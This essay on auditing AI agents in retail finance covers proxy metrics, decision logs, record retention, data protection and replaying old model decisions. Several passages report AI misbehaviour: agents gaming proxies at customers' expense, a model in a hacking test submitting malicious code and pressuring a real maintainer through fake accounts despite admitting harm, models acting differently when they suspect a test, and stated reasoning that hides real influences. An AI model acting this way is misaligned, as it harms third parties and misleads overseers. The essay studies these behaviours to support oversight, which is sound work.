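Older records show how early results related to later ones when nobody was trying to change the early ones. Training an agent to improve a proxy can break that relationship. An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop called this "metric gaming". Suppose people who use an app after seven days tend to be using it after sixty. A company that notifies everyone every seven days will increase use at day seven without necessarily making anyone more loyal.

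A pension company might reward its agent for high savings balances after a year, since prudent customers usually have them. The agent could raise balances by encouraging customers to put their spending on credit cards. Their savings would look healthy, but the measure would not include their debts.

Some changes to online platforms have had opposite effects in the short and long term. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An average can also hide such a reversal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change might greatly increase use among loyal subscribers while slightly putting off those close to leaving, so that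 average activity rises but more people cancel.

Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought such reversals were rare. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also examines 200 Netflix experiments, concludes that faster testing is probably worth some loss of reliability. That is sensible for a streaming service, which can usually undo a bad change, but much less so for a pension transfer. The experts also said that reversals were more common with pricing, content quality and aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and an agent that sells things may well be involved in all three.

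Optimising for a well-made index can still work. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), choosing how to treat customers based on their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice, but choosing based on a surrogate index did better. I suspect this differs from the credit card example because a rule that decides who gets which offer has far fewer ways to raise an index without improving the long-term outcome than an agent that talks to customers and moves their money.

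A deployer could keep some proxies out of training and use them only for monitoring, which partly protects them from gaming. But if managers keep releasing whichever version scores best on these hidden proxies, they will gradually select for versions that game them too.

### Proxies that would have worked

Two ratios would have shown a problem in the British cases without a forecast of any customer's future. Insurers paid out 20 per cent of PPI premiums in claims, and 79 per cent of British Steel members who received advice transferred, despite the presumption against transferring. Counting the clients each firm told to transfer would have been a more direct test, and a firm could have reported that figure within weeks.

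Neither ratio could identify the customers who had lost money, but each was hard to reconcile with good decisions across many cases. The claims ratio has the further advantage that an insurer under pressure to improve it can cut premiums or pay more claims, both of which help customers. The transfer ratio is easier to game, because before a case counted as advice, a firm could turn away people who were likely to stay.

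For AI agents, similar measures might include the share of eligible customers told about a state benefit, how often the recommended product is the one that pays the deployer most, and the share of retirement plans with withdrawals above a prudent rate. A deployer could calculate all of these daily. Someone outside the firm would need to set the prudent rate, or the measure could rely on the same overoptimistic forecast as the agent.

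### What regulators ask for

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes they get. The duty goes well beyond the disclosure rules of the PPI years, but firms still have to work out how to monitor an outcome that is twenty years away. CCTA's *From AI innovation to consumer outcomes* reports that the FCA has launched a review of how firms monitor outcomes and put things right in practice.

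In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from trials with firms. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says the examples explain how existing rules apply to AI and cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience. It advises companies to be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers.

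Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. Firms may have little time to find out. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers are warning of action over failings the FCA found at more than 200 companies.

The Mills Review proposes a more ambitious system called an agentic supervisory model. The FCA's own AI would track outcomes across firms in near real time and combine data on complaints and prices to find patterns that no single firm could see. It could also draft requests for information, but staff would approve them and remain responsible for decisions. Mills says the FCA's staff should never become mere observers of its AI. The regulator has begun to move this way. According to Latham & Watkins, its chief data officer described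 the FCA as becoming an "agentic regulator" in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026).

Such a system would be good at detecting sudden changes, like the surge in transfers out of the British Steel scheme, but only if it had the data. The scheme's trustees, whom the FCA did not regulate, held the data on those transfers. Most of the advisers worked for small firms, and Mills expects small firms to need longer to supply data in a suitable form.

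Real-time monitoring in 2026 cannot show whether a customer will run out of money in 2045. It can speed up the response to the first sign of harm, but it reveals that sign earlier only if someone chooses a good proxy. The retirement-income agent serves 1,600 people badly each year. If the harm takes seven years to appear and the fault takes two more to investigate and correct, the agent will have served 14,400 people badly. Cutting the response to two months would spare about 2,900 of them. A proxy that revealed the fault after one year would spare 9,600, even if the response still took two years.

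### Incident databases

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases of AI incidents and identified 9,001 recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two-thirds came from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose monitor groups news reports. Slow harm that makes no news is unlikely to appear in that monitor.

Allmendinger and colleagues treat any event where an AI system causes harm, even indirectly, as an incident. They also treat an ongoing episode as one incident, so harm that doesn't happen at a single moment can count. One entry concerns changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Those sites could measure their visitors, but a family that never hears about a state benefit has nothing comparable to measure.

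Many incident records also lack a date for the start of the harm. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and for 865 of them they had to use the date under which a database listed the incident instead. For slow harm, a reviewer needs the start date to know which customers to look for.

The OECD also distinguishes incidents from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. An agent that sets withdrawals too high might remain a hazard for years, so a database that accepts only reports of harm that has already happened would record it too late. A reporting form for such hazards would cover the agent's version, the dates it ran, the type of customer it served, the proxy that looks wrong and when the harm is expected to appear.

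Companies might not fill it in. In the matched sample, they reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't require them to tell the public. A deployer that voluntarily published a suspected slow harm would tell thousands of customers that they might have a claim.

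## Decision logs: what is recorded, how it is protected and how long it is kept

A company that suspects its retirement-income agent set withdrawals too high has to review the individual plans. By then the provider may have discontinued the model, and the staff who wrote the agent's instructions may have left. The agent's decision log is the best remaining evidence, and the company would struggle to blame anyone else if it were missing. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for its regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

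### What a stranger would need to know

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor has to answer about an agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Many logs lack the detail to answer the first. For example, a log might show that an agent queried a database on a certain day but leave out the query and the result, so nobody could reconstruct the action from it.

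A review can fail because the log lacks a single field. Suppose a rule requires the customer's approval before any payment. Software that checks a log against that rule can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. If the log has no field for approvals, the software will always reach the third result, however many other events the log contains. FCA reviewers had a similar problem when they reviewed the British Steel advice and rated 32 per cent of it unclear.

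Nian and colleagues limit this analysis to rules that software can check mechanically. Deciding whether a withdrawal plan suits a particular 66-year-old woman takes judgement, so a log can only supply the relevant facts.

The Singapore Consensus is an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend logging an agent's inputs, tool use and outputs, and the results of those outputs. They also recommend recording how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decision. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, add the conditions the agent started with, such as its objectives, permissions and configuration.

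For harms that appear years later, a log also needs to show what the customer saw, because mis-selling includes misleading people. A record for the invented retirement-income agent might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer's facts | Age 66, savings of £200,000, no other private pension. Debts: not asked |
| Mandate | Pay an income for life and adjust it as circumstances change. Customer agreed on 3 March 2028 |
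| Model and settings | Exact model version, randomness setting, full text of the company's instructions (version 17) |
| Documents retrieved | Forecast of returns, version 3: 5.5% a year above inflation. Full copy stored |
| Tool calls and results | Projection for £14,000 a year: money runs out at 95. Payment of £1,166.67 a month: confirmed |
| Options rejected | £11,000 a year. Reason given: customer wants more income early in retirement |
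| Approvals | Customer accepted in the app. No member of staff reviewed the plan |
| What the customer saw | "Your money should last until you are about 95." No figure for lower returns |

A reviewer in 2038 could find the fault quickly. The plan depends on a forecast of 5.5 per cent a year, and at 3 per cent the money would run out when she was 85. The record also shows that the agent never asked about debts. If the log held only the forecast's file name and the company had since overwritten the file, the reviewer would learn only that the plan had passed a projection. The model version and settings matter too, particularly for rerunning the decision.

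The deployer can record the exact model version only if it knows when the model changes. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask model developers to signal material changes, such as further training.

The agent's stated reason for rejecting £11,000 deserves less trust than the rest of the record. A model can give a plausible explanation that had little to do with its choice, whereas whether the payment went out can be checked. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't write its own log. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a separate program that sits between a model and its tools. It records each call the model makes, including the full arguments, the output, the time and whether Aegis allowed the call.

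Even Aegis, which can identify the agent that made a call, cannot always identify the person or agent that first set the task. If the retirement-income agent delegated its projection to another company's agent, the record might show a wrong projection without showing who had chosen the forecast. Bengio and colleagues say that whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents should keep such records coherent.

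### Making later changes visible

A company facing thousands of claims has a motive to alter or destroy its records. According to the FCA, an adviser it provisionally banned in September 2026 had destroyed client records. Tamper-evident logging makes changes to a log detectable, though it can't prevent them.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second piece of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

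*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*,

where *H* is the hash function, *eᵢ* is the new entry and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash. In practice it works like this:

1. When the agent acts, the logging program writes an entry and calculates its hash from the entry and the previous hash.
2. At the end of each day, the program sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as an auditor.
3. Years later, a reviewer recalculates every hash from the stored entries.
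4. The reviewer compares the result with the hash the auditor has held since that day.

If someone changes £14,000 to £11,000 in the woman's record, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. The second step is essential because a company that controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate the later hashes so that the chain looked intact, but it couldn't change the auditor's copy.

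A hash tree serves the same purpose as a hash chain. The program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, represents the whole set. To prove that one entry belongs to a set of about a million, the company needs to produce only that entry and 20 hashes, because one doubled 20 times is about a million. The company could give an ombudsman one customer's record, with proof that it is original, and reveal nothing readable about the others. With a chain, it would have to produce far more of the log for the same proof.

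Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace. The second prevents deletion and reordering, the third adds a hash chain, and the highest adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. A company that holds the signing key can still rewrite a log and sign it again, so signatures work best alongside hashes held elsewhere.

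The added computer time is a poor reason not to sign and chain records. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis produced signed and chained records and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, including the time to check it against policy. At that rate, if the retirement-income agent adjusted 20,000 customers' payments once a month, Aegis would add about 33 minutes of computer time a year. The researchers who ran the test also built Aegis, and the figure excludes the cost of storage and of staff to manage it.

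The protection has to start early because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing a log in 2035 can't show that nobody altered it before then. The protection may also need renewing. SHA-1, once a standard hash function, came out in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A pension customer might wait about as long, 22 years, between advice and retirement. A company keeping records for that long would have to hash the whole archive again with a newer function before the old one failed.

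A hash chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received the hash. It can't prove that the log is complete, because the program may have failed to record a conversation. It also can't prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the customer's form gave the wrong age, the chain would preserve the wrong age. An auditor can partly test completeness by comparing the log with records that other people hold. For instance, the model provider's bills would show how many times the agent used the model, and the bank's records would show every payment.

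Nobody can fully repair an incomplete log afterwards. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents produce, so that an auditor without logs can work out which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly in ordinary conditions, but only 22 to 24 per cent when the researchers removed every agent's identity. The method can't recover a fact that left no trace in the text, such as a question the agent should have asked.

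### Retention periods and latency

Even a perfect log is useless if the company deletes it before the harm appears. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the records should help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Article lists what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a credit-scoring system could comply without keeping everything a rejected applicant would need to prove a mistake.

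Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text of Article 19 reproduced by activeMind.legal. A guide from the aai-institute gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which might justify keeping logs much longer when the decision concerns a 30-year mortgage. Providers that are financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law instead. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which describes the system as a whole, available for ten years after putting the system on the market, according to *Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

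These duties haven't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that plans pension withdrawals doesn't obviously fall within the annex. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

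How long British financial firms must keep records depends on the product. The FCA's *COBS 9.5 Record keeping and retention periods for suitability records* requires firms to keep suitability records for pension transfers indefinitely. The minimum is five years for personal pensions and life policies, and three years for other advice under the same rules. The FCA's *SYSC 9.1 General rules on record-keeping* sets five years for business under MiFID, the European framework for investment services. It also requires firms to preserve the earlier contents of any corrected record and to prevent other alterations. The FCA's *COBS 9A.4 Record keeping and retention periods for suitability records*, which draws on an EU regulation, requires firms to keep records for insurance-based investments for at least as long as the customer relationship lasts.

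Default retention periods can be shorter than any of these. In 2025 Google Cloud's logging service deleted ordinary logs after 30 days unless the customer chose otherwise, while Amazon's CloudWatch kept them indefinitely unless the customer set a limit. OpenAI normally kept developers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days, so a deployer could not rely on its model provider to keep a backup copy.

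The table compares these periods with the seven years that the retirement-income agent's errors take to show.

| Record | Minimum period | Available after seven years? |
|---|---|---|
| EU automatic logs, high-risk AI | 6 months | Not guaranteed |
| EU technical documentation, high-risk AI | 10 years from the system's launch | Only for decisions in the first three years |
| UK pension transfer advice | Indefinite | Yes |
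| UK advice on personal pensions and life policies | 5 years | Not guaranteed |
| UK investment business under MiFID | 5 years | Not guaranteed |
| Other UK advice under COBS 9.5 | 3 years | Not guaranteed |
| UK and EU insurance-based investments | Length of the customer relationship | Yes, if the customer stays |
| Google Cloud ordinary logs, 2025 default | 30 days (fixed, not a minimum) | No |
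| Amazon CloudWatch logs, 2025 default | Until someone deletes them | Yes |

The ten-year period starts when the agent is launched, so it can end before a customer who joined late notices any harm. If a provider launched a high-risk agent in 2028, it could discard the documentation in 2038. If a customer joined in 2036 and noticed the harm in 2043, the documentation could already have been gone for five years.

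The retirement-income agent would probably fall under one of the five-year rules. The company could then lawfully discard the record of the agent's reasons for the original £14,000 plan two years before the first sign of trouble. It would still have the mandate, because a schedule in the FCA Handbook requires firms to keep client agreements for at least as long as the relationship lasts. A reviewer might therefore be able to establish what the customer authorised and what the agent paid her, but not why the agent treated the amount as safe.

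The longer period proved useful in the British Steel case. The redress scheme began about five years after most of the transfers, and firms could review their advice because they had been required to keep the files. The indefinite duty also covers a few related decisions, such as opting out of a pension scheme, but not decisions about how fast to spend a pension, which can take just as long to go wrong.

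There is also a gap when harm comes from not taking up a recommendation, because a firm need not keep its suitability records if the client doesn't proceed. If an agent recommends income protection insurance but explains it so badly that the customer declines, the firm can delete the evidence immediately. She might discover the loss only when she becomes too ill to work.

### The conflict with data protection law

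Data protection law limits what personal data organisations can record in decision logs and how long they can keep it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has its own version, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for their stated purposes. They must also collect no more than those purposes require.

An agent's log could contain much more personal information than an adviser's file. Over seven years the retirement-income agent would take on 140,000 customers, and many might mention an illness, a divorce or a child's debts. To preserve evidence for the 11,200 it served badly, the company would also have to keep the conversations of the other 128,800, because nobody could tell the two groups apart in advance. Bengio and colleagues note that logs can contain sensitive information, which makes them a target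 for attackers, so they need separate protection.

The GDPR allows organisations to refuse an erasure request if the law requires them to keep the data or if they need it for legal claims, so a firm can rely on the FCA's rule to keep a transfer file for 40 years. A company that keeps records for longer than any rule requires has a weaker case, because it must show that the mere possibility of a future claim makes them necessary. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation.

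Much of what a reviewer needs isn't personal data. The company's instructions to the agent, the forecast of returns and the model version apply to every customer, so a deployer could keep one copy of them indefinitely. That copy would have been enough to expose the 5.5 per cent assumption, but a reviewer would still need individual records to find out whom the assumption harmed and by how much.

A deployer could keep long-term records in a sealed archive. After two years, for example, it could encrypt the records and split the key with an independent custodian, so that neither could open them alone. They would open the archive for a complaint, a lookback review or a court order. Encrypted records still count as personal data, so the time limit still applies, but sealing them reduces the intrusion and makes a long retention period easier to justify.

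The retention period could match the life of the product, as it does for insurance-based investments. For a pension, that might mean keeping the record until the customer dies, plus enough time for their family to claim. This suits harms that appear late better than a fixed number of years, because the record lasts as long as the decision's effects. The period should probably continue even if the customer moves to another provider, since a bad plan made in their sixties can leave them short of money in their eighties, whichever provider they are with by then.

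A deployer can delete a customer's data and still detect tampering if it encrypts each customer's entries with a separate key before hashing them. Destroying a customer's key later makes their entries unreadable, but the hash chain can still be verified. This satisfies a customer who wants their data deleted, but it also destroys the evidence for any claim they might have had. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, restricted access and cryptographic methods as possible answers, but acknowledge that they haven't established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

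The simplest improvement would be for the FCA to extend its record-keeping rule for pension transfers to agents' decisions about pension withdrawals. Firms would then have a clear legal duty to keep the records and wouldn't have to guess what retention period a court would accept.

### When the log exists but nobody can get it

The Post Office Horizon scandal shows that a log may not help the people who need it, even when it is well protected and kept for years. Fujitsu built the Horizon accounting system for the Post Office, which introduced it in British branches from 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon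 could cause apparent shortfalls.

Fujitsu kept a detailed archive of branch transactions, with digital seals to reveal later changes. The sub-postmasters could not search it. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts, but its contract limited how many it could have without paying more, and it often prosecuted people without obtaining them. At the time, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The defendants needed the archive to challenge that presumption, but the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, controlled access to it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew.

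Better seals would have changed little, because a seal could confirm only that a transaction had not changed since Fujitsu archived it. A bug could still have created the transaction. The High Court also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, so an unaltered record could still attribute a transaction to the wrong person.

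An AI agent's deployer would be in much the same position as the Post Office. It would hold the log, or pay a supplier to hold it, and would lose money if the log revealed a fault. Customers can ask for their own personal data under the GDPR, but one customer's data may not reveal a pattern. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall needed to know that other branches had them as well, and the woman with the £14,000 plan would need to know that the agent had used the same forecast for thousands of others.

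Someone whose income doesn't depend on what the log shows should therefore be able to obtain all of it without the deployer's permission. In British finance that could be the FCA, the ombudsman or an independent reviewer, with the deployer paying for the extraction so that cost doesn't deter a review. Customers could also receive a signed copy of each important decision when the agent makes it. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal for a ledger in which users can inspect an agent's actions. Many customers would lose their copies over twenty years, but if even a few hundred kept theirs, the deployer could not safely alter the other records, and some evidence would survive if the company failed.

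### Blocking bad actions or auditing them

Because so much can go wrong with a log, a deployer might reasonably prefer to spend its money on stopping bad actions before they happen. If it blocks a harmful payment, there is no victim to compensate. A log doesn't prevent harm by itself. The woman whose money runs out at 85 would much rather have had a prudent plan at 66 than an excellent record of the imprudent one.

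Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal but argue that it doesn't remove the need for auditing. Somebody still has to explain why the program blocked an action, trace the actions it allowed and establish who overrode it. They add that the same program can block actions and keep records for auditing. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test while writing its records.

A program can immediately recognise those attacks, which included unauthorised tool use and attempts to extract data. The £14,000 plan was an authorised payment to the right customer for an amount she had accepted. A blocking program would have stopped it only if somebody had already written a rule about prudent withdrawals. Where such a rule is possible, the objection is right and the deployer should write it first, since a cap on withdrawals would protect more people than any archive. Blocking offers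 no protection against faults that nobody has thought of, but the log allows someone to find the affected customers later.

Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 240,000 payment adjustments a year would have about 2,900 of them held up needlessly, and the company would be tempted to loosen the rules. If a looser rule later let through a harmful plan, the log would record who had changed the rule and when.

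## Reconstructing an old AI decision

The retirement-income agent's log records that it rejected £11,000 a year because the customer wanted more income early in retirement. If the model still exists, a reviewer who doubts this can run the agent again on the customer's recorded facts, leaving out that wish, to see whether it still rejects the £11,000. The stored model has no memory of the case and has learned nothing since its training ended. A human adviser reconsidering a 2017 pension transfer today can't be tested this way, because the adviser knows how interest rates moved afterwards and may remember the client or be facing a claim.

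Suppose the reviewer runs three versions of the woman's record 100 times each and gets these invented results.

| Change to the record | Reruns that chose £14,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Wish for early income deleted | 90 |
| Forecast of returns cut from 5.5% to 3% a year | 8 |

The forecast drove the decision and the customer's wish had little effect, regardless of the reason recorded in the log. The reviewer now knows to look for everyone whose plan used that forecast. Reaching this finding requires the original model, the software and data around it, and a way to handle answers that vary from run to run.

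### Whether the model still exists

A model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Most deployers never have a copy of these, because they send requests to the provider's computers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates, and the models retired in 2026 had lasted between one year and just over two, counting from the dates in their names. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Some cloud platforms set their own dates, so a model may remain available a little longer there, but probably not for the seven years that the retirement-income agent's errors take to show.

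Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to let anyone use them, since the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Replaying an old Claude decision is therefore possible in principle, but the deployer would need Anthropic's help, and Anthropic might not want to help if the result could make it liable.

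A deployer can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such model. The deployer can store a copy and run it in 2038 without anyone's permission.

A deployer that rents its model could instead test it during the notice period before it is retired. It might take 1,000 past customers, change ten facts about each, one at a time, and run every version 20 times, for a total of 200,000 runs. The results would remain available after the model is gone, but they would cover only the facts that somebody thought to change, years before the first sign of harm.

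### The software and data around it

The agent's decision also depended on the company's instructions, its projection software and the documents it retrieved. The company can store all of these, but other firms' software will still change. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the newest version of its programming interface. Old requests that include the setting now return an error in that version.

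Recorded tool results work well as long as the rerun follows the original path. If the reviewer changes a fact, the agent may look up something new, such as the rules for a state benefit, and the log will have no result for that lookup. Someone then has to recover the old data or make up a plausible result. The further the rerun departs from the original, the more it depends on these recovered or invented results.

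### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable option and the answers should be the same.

Rerunning the same model on the same input can produce a different answer because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that servers process several users'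 requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch affects how the computer splits up its sums. When two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. A customer's pension plan could therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation in a model's answers to calculations in which the order of addition depended on the batch. The company gave the same prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, according to *The Unseen Variable*. After it rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

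*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the initial overhead of making a model's answers repeatable at about 61.5 per cent, falling to about 34 per cent after the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, adapted the method. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could cut a whole batch's output by 56 per cent. Its method runs requests at full speed, then checks the ones that must be repeatable and redoes any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep mostly standard software but control the shape of the batch, partly by filling empty places with padding. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeatable calculation with minimal overhead, and *Vosti* (2026) adds a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, the software behaves as intended.

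None of this helps with a decision that the agent made in the ordinary mode. If the company switches on repeatable calculation in 2035, it will get the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the customer got in 2028. The company might also need the old hardware, because different types of chip can round differently. If it used the repeatable mode from the start, rerunning the decision is a strong check on its records, because an exact match on a long answer is good evidence that the logged inputs are genuine.

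### How many reruns are enough

A reviewer who can't reproduce the original answer can still estimate how often the agent would have made the bad choice. If it does so in a share *p* of *n* reruns, the margin of error is about

*2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

at the usual 95 per cent level. With 100 reruns the margin is at most 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is at most 5. When no rerun goes wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about *3/n*. A hundred clean reruns are thus compatible with a 3 per cent failure rate, or 600 of the 20,000 customers who join each year.

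A reviewer can learn very little from a single rerun. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test. A reviewer who saw only one of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a four in five chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. Even with all 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

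Finding out whether a fact mattered takes more reruns when its influence is small. Detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent takes about 400 reruns with the fact and 400 without it, by the same rule that gave the size of customer cohorts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

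### An incident that AISI replayed

In a July 2026 hacking test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model had access to the real internet. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it targeted as simulated. A reader of the transcript might conclude that it had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise.

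Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replay:

1. They took the transcript up to the moment before the model submitted the code and condensed it into a summary, as agent software routinely does on long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real.
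3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented the replies to its actions, so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

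Correcting the mistake about the maintainer didn't stop the attacks, so that mistake can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that favours finishing the task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. Replay can show which facts change an outcome without showing how training made the model respond to them that way.

The finding is also a reason not to rely only on interviewing an agent about an old decision. The retirement-income agent might correctly answer that £14,000 a year is too much for a woman with £200,000, and still recommend that amount when it next writes her plan.

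A model that suspects a test may not act as it did in use. If its reasoning treats everything as simulated, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid, which is why the AISI researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay. A model may also behave better because it suspects that someone is grading its conduct. The researchers couldn't tell whether newer Claude models attacked less because their training had improved or because they more often recognised an alignment test. A real customer's file should look less like a test than an invented one, although made-up tool replies could still make the model suspicious.

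### Whether the stated reasons are true

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test on it through the company's service.

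The AISI study found problems in much newer models. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. When asked whether the maintainer was real, every model tested gave some invalid arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

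A reviewer who has only a log can still check whether an agent's weak arguments tend to favour the same outcome. Honest mistakes should point in different directions. If the weak arguments nearly always favour larger withdrawals, or the product that pays the most commission, something other than the customer's circumstances is probably influencing the agent.

Human advisers have long given reasons that explained little about how they reached a recommendation. A suitability letter is meant to tell a client why a recommendation fits, but in the British Steel case advisers often wrote these letters from generic templates. A reviewer could recognise a template because the same paragraph appeared in many files. A language model can write a different, personal-looking explanation for each of 11,200 customers. The company could still test a sample of these explanations by replay, which was not possible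 with the letters.

Even if the reason given for a decision was false, it is still good evidence of what the company told the customer. The customer may have a complaint about being misled, regardless of how the model reached its choice.

### Which of several agents was at fault

Suppose one agent collects the customer's information, another supplies the forecast, a third writes the plan and a fourth checks it. If different companies run them, who pays depends on which agent failed.

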